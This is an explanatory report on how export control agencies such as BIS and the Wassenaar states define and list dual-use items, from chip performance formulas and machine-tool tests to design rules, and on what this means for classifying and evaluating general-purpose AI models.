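# How export control agencies classify emerging dual-use capabilities, and what this implies for AI model evaluation

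## Export controls and general-purpose AI models: the basic terms

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technology can be sent abroad. Some cover weapons, while others cover dual-use items such as machine tools, lasers, chemicals, navigation equipment and encryption software, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the main statute for dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), whose definition of dual-use also includes terrorism and law enforcement uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These contain the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of items that may need a licence. Since 2025, the US government has also applied this body of law to AI models.

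According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), export controls most often aim to keep an item from particular recipients. For example, the United States has tried to stop foreign terrorist groups from acquiring dangerous biological agents. It has also barred US companies from selling some items even when buyers could get them elsewhere, such as voice-print analysers for governments that imprison dissidents, and has restricted trade to show disapproval of another state's conduct.

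Foreign availability is the extent to which a buyer can get an equivalent item from sources outside an export control. If another country sells the same item, keeping it from a buyer is difficult, because a refused customer can buy it there and the home exporter loses the sale. Congress has told the government to take foreign availability into account since 1969, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2021). It is also the main reason governments draw up their control lists together.

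### From COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments first did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. By January 1950 nine countries, including the United States, Britain and France, had agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet Union and its allies, and membership later grew to 17. COCOM was not based on a treaty, and its members never published the lists. They agreed on changes by consensus, and each enacted them in its own law. Any member could veto another's sale of certain highly controlled items to a proscribed country. The members closed COCOM on 31 March 1994, after the Cold War ended. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM, they kept using the old lists until the new arrangement was ready. It began work in 1996 with 33 founding states, including Russia, and now has 42.

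Wassenaar kept the consensus rule but dropped the veto over exports. The consensus rule has since left some proposed controls without agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat describes its decisions as "politically binding", meaning that no treaty obliges a state to carry them out. NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons threats, notes in its profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* that there is no formal mechanism to enforce them. Each state puts the agreed lists into national law and decides licence applications for itself. If one state refuses a sale, the others can still approve a similar one.

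The Wassenaar dual-use list has more than 1,000 items. Member states choose items partly based on whether they can be specified clearly and objectively. Most of the Commerce Control List implements US commitments to Wassenaar and to three other groups of states, which cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological items. The United States also adds some controls of its own.

### How an exporter works out whether it needs a licence

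The exporter first determines jurisdiction, meaning whether the item is "subject to the EAR". Nearly everything of US origin is. Some foreign-made goods are too, if they contain more than a set share of controlled US content or were made with certain US technology. Published technology and software are generally not subject to the EAR, except for some encryption software and for files used to make firearms.

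If the regulations do apply, the outcome depends on five types of facts listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last includes financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.

Prospectors use gravity meters to look for oil and ore. Entry 6A007 on the Commerce Control List covers some of these instruments and lists three reasons for controlling them: national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. A company that makes gravity meters may decide for itself whether its product fits the entry, or it may ask BIS, which must answer. If the company classifies its product wrongly, it still has to get any licence that the correct classification requires.

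The exporter next checks the Country Chart, which has a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control. If the customer's country has an X in any of the columns named in the entry, the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies. For Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, the exporter skips the chart and uses separate embargo rules.

So far the company has checked only the item and the country, but a harmless-looking product can also go to the wrong customer. BIS addresses this through ten general prohibitions. Three depend on the list and the chart. The other seven generally apply to every item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the list. Under them, an exporter may not violate an order denying someone export privileges, supply a prohibited end use or end user without authorisation, or go ahead with a sale knowing that a violation is about to occur. A licence requirement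 that depends on the use or the user is called an end-use control, and it can apply even to an ordinary pump or laptop.

A company that needs a licence may still be able to ship without applying for one if a licence exception covers the export. Licence exceptions are standing permissions in the regulations, each with its own conditions. One allows certain listed items to go to low-risk countries if the recipient first states in writing that it understands the conditions and will follow them. Exceptions generally do not override the seven prohibitions on activities. Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) reproduces the official flow chart, in which the exporter checks those prohibitions even after finding an exception.

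If no exception fits, the company applies to BIS for a license. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Officials who disagree can appeal through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the process must end within 90 days of registration, although requests for more information can pause the count and a final appeal to the President has no deadline. A criminal violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both.

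Most trade in listed goods needs no licence. For 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security counted $6.5 billion of exports under its licences and $14.3 billion under its licence exceptions. Another $152.6 billion of listed goods needed no licence for the sale in question. Being on the list therefore means that the government has described an item and may want to review some sales of it, but it seldom means a ban.

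### Reading an ECCN

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* explains the characters using 3A001 as an example.

| Character | What it means in 3A001 |
|---|---|
| 3 | Category: electronics. There are ten categories, from 0 (nuclear and miscellaneous) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion). |
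| A | Product group: equipment, assemblies and components. B is test, inspection and production equipment, C materials, D software and E technology. |
| 0 | Highest-ranking reason for control: national security. A 1 here would mean missile technology, a 2 nuclear non-proliferation, a 3 chemical and biological weapons. |
| 0 | Read together with the digit before it, this helps to show whether several states agreed on the control. A 99 in these two places marks a control that the United States applies alone. |
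| 1 | Serial number, to tell neighbouring entries apart. |

Categories 1 to 9 match the nine categories of the Wassenaar dual-use list, so an engineer who knows one list can navigate the other.

The code indicates the kind of item more reliably than the reasons for control. The digits of 6A007, the entry for gravity meters, indicate national security controls, but the entry is also controlled for missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The code for advanced AI chips, 3A090, is more misleading. Its digits fall in the national security range, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) imposes the worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful of these chips as a regional stability control. An exporter therefore has to read the entry itself. Each entry has a heading, a section on licence requirements, a section on licence exceptions,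 and a list of the items it covers, which usually contains the technical detail.

Products that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are classified as EAR99, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls a "basket" for everything it has not specified. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's trade promotion agency, contrasts this broad class with narrow entries such as 0A979, which covers police helmets and shields. According to BIS's *Classify your item*, EAR99 items need no licence in most situations, but they may need one for a prohibited user, use or destination. A new technology subject to the EAR therefore starts as EAR99 unless an existing entry describes it. Until BIS writes an entry that does, it has to rely on embargoes and on controls over users and uses.

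### What a general-purpose AI model is

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input and returns a result. Its developers first choose the operations and their arrangement, called the architecture, and write them in code. The program produces nothing meaningful until the developers train it on large quantities of data. During training, an optimisation algorithm scores the outputs and adjusts the model weights, which are the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned.

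Training the largest models takes large clusters of advanced chips, but their architecture is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so the weights are the part worth protecting or stealing. The Bureau of Industry and Security made this point in its 2025 rule, which created a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The 4 is the category for computers, and the E is the group for technology.

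In export control, "technology" means the know-how for designing and making a product. J. Fred Bucy, then president of Texas Instruments, used the word this way in 1977 when he wrote that "technology is not science and it is not products." Model weights fit that meaning awkwardly, because people run them on a computer to perform tasks rather than read them to learn how to build something.

Most people who use an advanced model never have a copy of its weights. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users receive only its output. Some developers instead publish the weights as a file that anyone can download, run, copy and alter. The 2025 rule required companies to have a licence, or an exception, to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to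 any country. Published weights needed neither, and BIS placed no new restriction on access through apps and APIs. BIS was worried about theft, because a thief can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere immediately. US law also counts some disclosures to foreigners inside the United States as exports.

How well safeguards work also depends on how people access the model. Developers filter prompts and responses, check who holds each account, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards stay in place when the model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can tighten them or cut off a user. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters or account checks. The trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can weaken or remove them. Testing a model with its safeguards on may therefore give different results from testing it with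 them off.

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. Its developers train it on a large and varied body of text, including letters, program code, textbooks and technical manuals, and it learns to continue text of all these kinds. The same weights produce both letters and working code. To help a programmer repair a program, the model has to trace what the code does and identify where it goes wrong, and someone who wants to break into the program needs the same help. The model has no separate component for finding flaws that an inspector could point to or a developer could leave out.

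In 2025, BIS expected AI models to bring benefits in medicine, education and climate modelling. It also relied on US intelligence assessments that the models could support powerful offensive cyber operations and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. Those assessments concerned what models might come to enable, and did not give officials a way to tell whether a particular model had those capabilities.

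Export control lists describe items built for a particular purpose. But people discover a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities after building it, by drawing them out with prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Can agencies classify such a model the way they classify a laser or a machine tool, and what would a test of its abilities need in order to serve as the legal criterion?

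## How a control list describes an item

A list entry has to let a company work out, from facts it can obtain, whether its product is the thing described. The Wassenaar states treat this as one of the tests for listing anything at all. Under the selection criteria in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), a dual-use item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. The states then evaluate it on four more points:

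- foreign availability outside the participating states;
- whether states can effectively control its export;
- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it;
- whether another group of states already controls it, in which case Wassenaar normally should not.

The criteria have no weights or minimum scores. A technique that any engineer can learn from a textbook may matter to an army and still be a poor candidate for control, because no government could stop it from spreading abroad.

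Wassenaar's drafting guidelines describe how to write a clear and objective specification. Samuel Evans (2009) first made them public in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. Drafters should use control parameters, which are measurable properties with thresholds, and choose ones the industry already knows. They can add a technical note with a test method. They should avoid "subjective controls", which treat the same item differently depending on its use. As an example of this mistake, the guidelines cite a note in the control list itself that exempts certain microprocessors if they are for civil cars or trains. One of the officials who led the revision of the guidelines told Evans that it was hard to find an entry that followed them perfectly.

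Entries identify items in four main ways: by performance calculated from a specification, by performance in a prescribed test, by design, and by contribution to another listed item. Many entries use more than one.

### Performance worked out from a datasheet

The entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, relies mostly on arithmetic. The text that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published in January of that year uses two control parameters. One is total processing performance, or TPP:

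TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second. In each of these computations, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what it does when it runs a neural network. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the larger input to the multiplication. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so an exporter can usually multiply the speed on the datasheet by the bit length.

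The other parameter is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The area includes only dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that modern factories produce.

Paragraph 3A090.a covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its performance density is at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers some chips below those limits, such as one with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a performance density between 1.6 and 5.92.

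The H100 is a data-centre chip that many companies have used to train AI models. The datasheet from its maker, NVIDIA, gives these peak speeds for the SXM version, in trillions of operations per second:

| Number format | Speed on the datasheet | Speed without sparsity | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| FP16 | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| FP64 (tensor cores) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

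The third column halves NVIDIA's headline speeds for the shorter formats because they assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which a footnote in NVIDIA (2024), a version of the datasheet with rounder numbers, gives as half the headline speed. BIS also uses the highest value that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and the highest TPP among the formats. The H100 therefore scores 15,832, over three times the threshold. Forgetting the sparsity rule would give 31,664, and using the rounder datasheet would give 16,000, but all three figures lead to the same classification.

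The H100's TPP is high enough for 3A090.a to cover it without the density test. Its density is about 19.4, on a die of roughly 814 square millimetres. The density test is for smaller chips. If a designer split the H100's circuits evenly among four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4, so 3A090.a would cover all four. The designer would have to split the circuits among ten chips to get each one's TPP under 1,600.

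The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first used a different formula. Its October 2022 rule multiplied bit length by "TOPS", trillions of operations per second, without defining an operation. Companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition either. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with total processing performance (TPP). It had considered writing a guide for practitioners but decided it was better to simplify the entry.

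A formula can also be clear and measure the wrong thing. Until 2006 the United States rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce dropped this formula because it rated systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors as highly as specially ordered vector computers, which mattered more to national security. Its replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more and gives vector processors three times the weight of others.

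Scientific simulation often needs 64-bit numbers, whereas neural networks work well with shorter ones. The last row of the table shows that the H100 would fall below 4,800 if BIS looked only at its 64-bit speed. Officials therefore have to decide which use of the machine worries them before they can write a threshold.

A chip's datasheet is also not always enough to classify it under 3A090. If a chip has a TPP below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, it falls outside both paragraphs, whatever its density. Two chips with identical scores can therefore be classified differently because their makers market them to different customers. In 2023 a company asked BIS about a router or switch component that exceeded the limits. BIS replied that it had not meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that the related entry for computers, 4A090, covered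 only general-purpose ones. It gave a DNA sequencing appliance as an example of a machine outside that category. But it refused to exempt ordinary computers on the grounds that they contained only one controlled chip.

Once officials have a parameter that exporters can calculate, they can reuse it in other rules. A November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that give companies based in China and certain other countries a significant amount of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s.

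### Performance in a prescribed test

Machine tools cut metal into precise shapes, including parts for engines and missiles. Their precision depends on how well each one was built, so a peak figure in a brochure is not enough to describe them. The Wassenaar list therefore refers to a physical test, ISO 230-2, published by the International Organization for Standardization.

The tester chooses target positions along one axis of the machine, at least five per metre if the axis is two metres or shorter. The machine moves to each target five times from one direction and five times from the other, while an instrument such as a laser interferometer records where it stops. For each target and direction, the tester calculates the standard deviation of the five stopping positions and multiplies it by four. The largest result in each direction is the machine's unidirectional positioning repeatability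 for that direction. The list uses the smaller of the two values, and a smaller value means a better machine.

The list covers a lathe that can coordinate two or more axes to cut a contour if its repeatability is 0.9 micrometres or less on an axis shorter than one metre. For example, if such a lathe's stopping positions at the worst target have a standard deviation of 0.2 micrometres, its repeatability is 0.8 micrometres and it is on the list. A standard deviation of 0.25 micrometres would give a repeatability of 1.0 micrometre, which is too high for the lathe to be covered.

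The list used to set these limits on positioning accuracy, which is how close the tool comes to the position the operator asked for. Accuracy includes errors that are the same every time. If a tool always stops five micrometres too far along, its maker can measure the error and store a correction in the controller. Measured accuracy therefore depends partly on this correction, which a buyer may be able to improve after delivery. Repeatability is how closely the tool returns to the same position on each attempt. It is a better guide to what the buyer is getting, because the remaining scatter comes from friction, bearings, heat and the quality of construction, which software cannot easily correct.

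Machines of the same model also differ. The list lets states accept a stated value for a whole model instead of testing every unit. To get this value, the builder tests five machines and averages the results for each axis. If a model falls just outside the control, the builder should confirm the figure every eighteen months. Classifying by model is practical, but it means an unusually good machine of an uncontrolled model can be exported without a licence.

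Other entries specify measurement conditions but not a whole test. Chip factories use etching machines to remove one material while leaving another in place. Entry 3B001 covers certain machines that remove silicon germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. The ratio depends on how much germanium the alloy contains, so the Bureau of Industry and Security added a technical note that specifies a germanium content of at least 30%. Without that condition, a manufacturer could test with an alloy that gave a lower ratio and truthfully report the result.

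### Design

Some items have no useful threshold. A bracket for a missile, for example, may be no stronger than a bracket for a washing machine. Control lists often cover such parts when they are "specially designed" for a listed item. The EAR defines this term through a sequence of steps that lawyers call "catch and release", although the wording suggests a test of the engineer's intentions.

The definition catches an item in either of two situations:

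- as a result of its development, the item has properties peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance, characteristics or functions in the entry;
- the item is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with something described on the Commerce Control List or on the State Department's list of weapons.

The catch for parts is very broad, since it reaches every screw in a controlled machine. The definition then releases a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software if any one of these applies:

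- the government has already ruled, through a formal procedure, that it belongs in EAR99 or in an entry that does not use the term "specially designed";
- it is a fastener, washer, spring, wire or another of the simple parts that the definition names;
- it has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part in production for an item that is unlisted or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons;
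- its developer knew that it would go into both controlled items and items of that less sensitive kind;
- its developer made it as a general-purpose product, with no particular item in mind;
- its developer knew that it would go only into less sensitive items.

The definition initially covers a cooling fan in a controlled computer because the fan is a component for use in a listed item. It releases the fan if the manufacturer already makes the same one for ordinary office computers. It can also release a new fan being developed for both types of computer, but the manufacturer needs documents from the time of development to show what it knew. A new fan developed only for the controlled computer stays under control, even if it moves no more air than the others.

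The definition can therefore be used to classify the fan, though this requires some record-keeping. Two physically identical parts can be classified differently if one company kept its design papers and the other lost them. The releases do not apply to complete machines, materials or technology, so exporters of those have to rely on the words "peculiarly responsible", which are harder to apply.

### Technology that is "required"

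Control lists also cover technology, which in export control means know-how. A factory that makes a controlled chip relies on a great deal of know-how, including how to run the air conditioning, so the lists generally cover only technology "required" for a listed item. This is the portion peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance, characteristics or functions.

The EAR give the example of a product that is controlled if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach only 399 megahertz with methods A, B and C, but reaches 400 by adding methods D and E. Only D and E are "required" and therefore controlled, even though the manufacturer uses all five methods to make the controlled product.

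Under Wassenaar's General Technology Note, which Evans reproduces, software (D) and technology (E) stay controlled even when a company wants to use them for an uncontrolled product. The note exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. It also exempts the minimum technology a customer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that is uncontrolled or already authorised for export.

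The example is simple because there is a clear step from 399 to 400. Engineers often reach a threshold through many small improvements instead. If ten methods each add the same amount of speed, and a product needs all ten to reach the limit, each method looks essential but none is more responsible than the others. An exporter then has to judge what the word "peculiarly" adds to the definition, and two careful exporters could disagree. The definition works best when a particular method is known to make the difference.

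### Who applies the description

The exporter usually classifies the item itself, by making the calculation or running the test and keeping the evidence. A company can instead ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by submitting the technical specifications and its own proposed classification, and the regulations give BIS 14 calendar days to reply. The reply identifies which entry applies to the item as the company described it, but it does not determine whether the item belongs under the State Department's weapons rules instead, and it is not a licence.

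A company that misclassifies a product may export it illegally, so it needs to know the classification before it ships the product, and preferably before it designs it. A chip takes years to develop, and its designer can use the TPP formula to calculate its score long before the first one leaves the factory.

A clear limit helps companies design around it. After the October 2022 rule, NVIDIA sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose slower links to other chips kept them outside the control. BIS rewrote the entry a year later to cover both. A vaguer rule might have deterred those sales, but it would also have left makers of harmless products unsure whether it covered them.

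Self-classification relies on the exporter having the facts, but a foundry (a contract chip factory) may not have them. Its customer designs the chip, and a dishonest customer could understate the TPP. The January 2025 rule requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. The foundry can overcome this presumption with a datasheet or statement from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, but the word of any other customer is not enough.

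The rule also allows some foundries and packaging companies to use a substitute that they can check themselves, the number of transistors, which they estimate by multiplying the transistor density that the manufacturing process allows by the area of the chip. This may overstate the true number, but if the result is below 30 billion, and the packaging took place at an approved company or outside certain countries, the presumption no longer applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore accepted a cruder measurement from someone else where it did not trust the person holding the best one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for such chips.

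### Evans's objection

Evans, who studied how officials wrote and revised the control lists, argues that the definition of a technology depends as much on the people who deal with it as on its physical properties. Officials who see dual-use technology mainly as a security problem want broad entries, while those who see it mainly as something to sell want narrow ones. The final list uses parameters that both groups can accept.

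His evidence comes partly from the old COCOM lists. At first these just named technologies, and the entry for computers was one line long. From 1958 the members moved towards listing parameters, and by 1976 the computer entry ran to three two-column pages. The entries grew because European members, who traded more with the Soviet bloc, had pressed for looser controls, and it took more words to define a narrower control.

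Evans tries to count the technologies in the 1976 entry for electronic components but cannot, because the entry consists of categories, subcategories and exceptions to the exceptions. The classification of one group of packaged circuits depended on the type of case, resistance to radiation and whether the circuit was an operational amplifier with five listed characteristics. He concludes that an entry is a set of characteristics rather than the name of a thing.

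The chip entry supports much of this. Nothing in physics makes 4,800 the point at which a chip becomes dangerous, and the exemption for chips not meant for data centres protects a commercial market. But the argument is stronger about how officials choose a parameter than about how exporters apply it. A negotiated definition can be predictable if it ends in something both sides can measure. Once the entry exists, an American exporter and a Chinese customer who disagree about the policy will still both calculate 15,832 for the H100.

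### The four ways applied to model weights

A general-purpose AI model is easiest to classify by a figure from the developer's records, either the number of weights or the number of arithmetic operations used in training. BIS chose training compute for 4E091, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, before removing the entry in November 2026. A company could use either count to classify its model without asking anyone. For the H100, the formula measures what the buyer wants, which is fast arithmetic, but there is no formula for calculating from a model's weights how well it can find flaws in software.

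A prescribed test comes closer to measuring that ability, and it can produce a pass or fail if the rule fixes the conditions. The conditions are simple to fix for a lathe, because the tester gives the machine one kind of instruction and measures where it stops. A model accepts any text, and its result can change with the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the safeguards. A technical note would have to specify all of these, as the note on etching machines specifies the germanium content. Even then, the result would apply only under those conditions. A buyer who found better prompts could get more from the same weights, much as the owner of a lathe could once improve its accuracy with a new correction table.

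A design rule usually gives the wrong answer when the concern is what a model can do. If BIS treated weights as software, the release for general-purpose products would exempt most models, however dangerous their abilities. The rule would mainly cover models trained for a listed purpose, such as producing the intrusion software that other entries already mention. If BIS treated weights as technology, as it did in 4E091, the releases would not apply, and the exporter would have to test the model to find out whether it had properties peculiarly responsible for a listed function.

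The term "required" gives no stable answer for model weights. Suppose that an engineer uses a model to help design a chip with a TPP above 4,800. To treat the weights like methods D and E, an exporter would have to know that the engineer would have stayed below the limit without them. That depends on the engineering team's skill, so the same file could be "required" for one customer and not for another. The exporter also cannot separate out the responsible portion of the weights and license only that, because the weights used for chip design are also used for unrelated tasks, such as writing letters.

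## How a technology comes to be called emerging and gets listed

Before officials can choose a control parameter, a government has to decide that a technology needs a control list entry. It can propose one to the other Wassenaar states, which takes a year or more and needs everyone's agreement, or it can write one into its own law. The United States also has a procedure for technologies it calls "emerging". In 2018 BIS named AI as a candidate.

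### A year of list revision at Wassenaar

Every change to the Wassenaar list starts as a proposal from a member state, though the idea often comes from elsewhere. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, writes that additions tend to come from governments, often from defence ministries. Companies tend to ask for deletions, usually because they need licences for products that foreign competitors can sell freely. A licensing officer may want an entry rewritten because exporters keep misreading it.

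The proposal form has thirteen sections. The sponsoring state gives the current and proposed text, then explains how the change meets the selection criteria. A state that wants a wider control usually points to a military danger. For example, in a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, the sponsoring state argued that the lasers were small and efficient enough to run on batteries, so someone could build a portable weapon that dazzled people hundreds of metres away. A state that wants a narrower control usually argues that the item no longer meets one of the criteria, perhaps because countries outside the arrangement now sell it.

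The proposal then goes through a yearly cycle:

- In early March, the state uploads it to a secure system so that the others can work out their positions.
- In June, technical officials from the member states meet for two weeks as the Experts Group. They set up working groups on the harder proposals and finish with a poll of every state on every proposal.
- Over the summer, officials negotiate parameters and thresholds informally.
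- In the autumn, the Experts Group meets again and sends any agreed text to the Plenary, the annual meeting of all the members.
- In December, the Plenary ratifies the changes.
- Each state then puts them into its own law. A country that uses the Wassenaar list directly can do this at once, but others take almost a year to translate the text or fit it into a different list.

The group considers about 60 proposals in an average year, settling some quickly and carrying others over. By an unwritten rule, a proposal can remain under consideration for three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw it and start again with a new version.

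According to Evans, a proposal takes at least a year to become national law, and often much longer. For computers in the 1990s, it took around two years, long enough for their performance to double. Officials did not want to hold up ordinary trade, so they had to guess how powerful an ordinary computer would be by the time the new threshold took effect.

The most recent plenary with a published outcome took place in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the states updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed survey equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also deleted entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer consider militarily significant. The *Implementation Progress Report 2025* from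 the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, adds that the states revised the power thresholds for lasers and raised the energy density threshold for rechargeable batteries.

These changes mostly adjust controls on familiar products. Neither document mentions a new entry for a field such as quantum computing. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and the states had published no outcome by 5 December.

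### New controls without Russia's agreement

Under the consensus rule, any one of the 42 states can block a change to the list. This happened before the war in Ukraine. Evans wrote in 2014 that several states had vetoed all of a year's changes to make a wider political point. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (Helder, 2025) reports that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto.

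Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check which state objected to which proposal. The EEAS report cites only "geopolitical tensions" to explain why the export control groups have struggled to add new items. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes progress at Wassenaar as "effectively stalled". That fits the record on new technologies, but Russia and the other members still agreed on smaller revisions at the 2025 plenary.

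States that wanted the blocked controls began to adopt them on their own. Helder names the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom. The United States followed in September 2024 with a BIS rule on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some metal 3D printers. Several of these national laws closely matched because the governments had already discussed the controls at Wassenaar.

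The British entry for quantum computers of April 2024 used the same figures as the American one, 4A906. Both cover a computer with 34 to 99 working qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, if a basic two-qubit operation goes wrong no more than once in 10,000 attempts. For a computer with 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is one error in 1,000. BIS created a licence exception for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to copy the American text.

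In the European Union, separate national lists meant that a company might need a licence in one member state but not in its neighbour. EU law already partly addressed this. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), the European Commission publishes the member states' lists together, and any member state can then require a licence for items on another's list, though none has to.

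Adding the new controls to the common EU list was legally harder. The Commission can amend the list by itself, but only "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted in the international groups. Wassenaar had not adopted the controls, so it was unclear whether any such commitment existed. The Commission raised this problem in a January 2024 white paper and suggested that its existing power might still allow it to add items that had been blocked in the international groups despite other members' support.

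In June 2025 the member states agreed that EU-wide controls were feasible and necessary, and the Commission adopted them on 8 September. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission (2025) argues that its power to adopt controls extends to commitments member states have made as Wassenaar members, even if the items are not yet on the Wassenaar list. On this reading, EU members can still commit to controlling an item that a Russian veto has kept off the list.

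The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had two months to object. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, this was the first annual update to include such items. The new entries form the "500 series", named after the last three characters of codes such as 3B501. They include quantum computers and the equipment that cools them, tools for making advanced chips, and additive manufacturing machines. The United Kingdom adopted its own version a month later, replacing the entries it had written in 2024.

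The Commission has already extended the series with another update, which it adopted on 14 September 2026 and which took effect on 20 November. According to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export software company AEB, the additions under 3B501 include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers. The entry for electronic components, 3A501, now covers more types of chip.

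These national and EU controls have restored some of the coordination that Wassenaar lost, but exporters still have to check each version because, as Pillsbury warns, the American, British and EU entries differ in scope. The controls also do not bind Russia or any other Wassenaar member that has not adopted them.

### What "emerging" means in US law

Congress had created a procedure for new technologies before the Russian vetoes began. Section 1758 of ECRA, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires the President to run a regular process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and other agencies. They have to identify emerging and foundational technologies that meet two conditions:

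- the technology is essential to the national security of the United States;
- it does not already belong to certain groups of "critical technologies", which mainly cover items on existing control lists.

The statute does not define "emerging" or specify how new a technology has to be. In practice, a technology qualifies because officials consider it essential to national security and the lists do not yet cover it. A twenty-year-old technique could meet both conditions if its military use had only just become clear.

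The term "critical technologies" comes from the law on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. A technology that BIS controls under section 1758 also becomes a critical technology under that law. A new listing may therefore affect a start-up's foreign investors as well as its customers. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains that section 1758 was part of a larger effort to reform foreign investment review.

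The agencies must draw on public and classified information, the committee's reviews and the advice of outside experts. They must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether the control would slow the technology's spread. The process must include a period for public comment.

BIS then decides what licence requirement to impose. The requirement must at least cover countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, so it covers China. BIS can also impose interim controls before it finishes a regulation, for example by telling one company that it needs a licence. It did this to Anthropic in June 2026, relying on section 1758.

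In the U.S. Code's statement of policy, Congress describes the search for emerging technologies as a supplement to the usual updating of the multilateral lists. The State Department has to propose each technology to the relevant international group. If the group has not adopted the control after three years, the responsible agency can decide whether national security justifies keeping the U.S. control without the other countries.

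### The 2018 notice

On 19 November 2018, the Commerce Department asked the public how it should identify emerging technologies, the law firm MassPoint (2018) reported. The notice, which imposed no licence requirements, listed 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, quantum information, additive manufacturing, hypersonics, and AI and machine learning. The AI category had eleven examples, such as neural networks, computer vision, natural language processing and AI chips.

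These were names of research fields, which are too broad for a control list. Computer vision, for instance, includes both missile guidance and photo-sorting software. Natural language processing was already used for translation and customer service. To write an entry, BIS would have had to find a property that separated the few dangerous products in each field from the rest.

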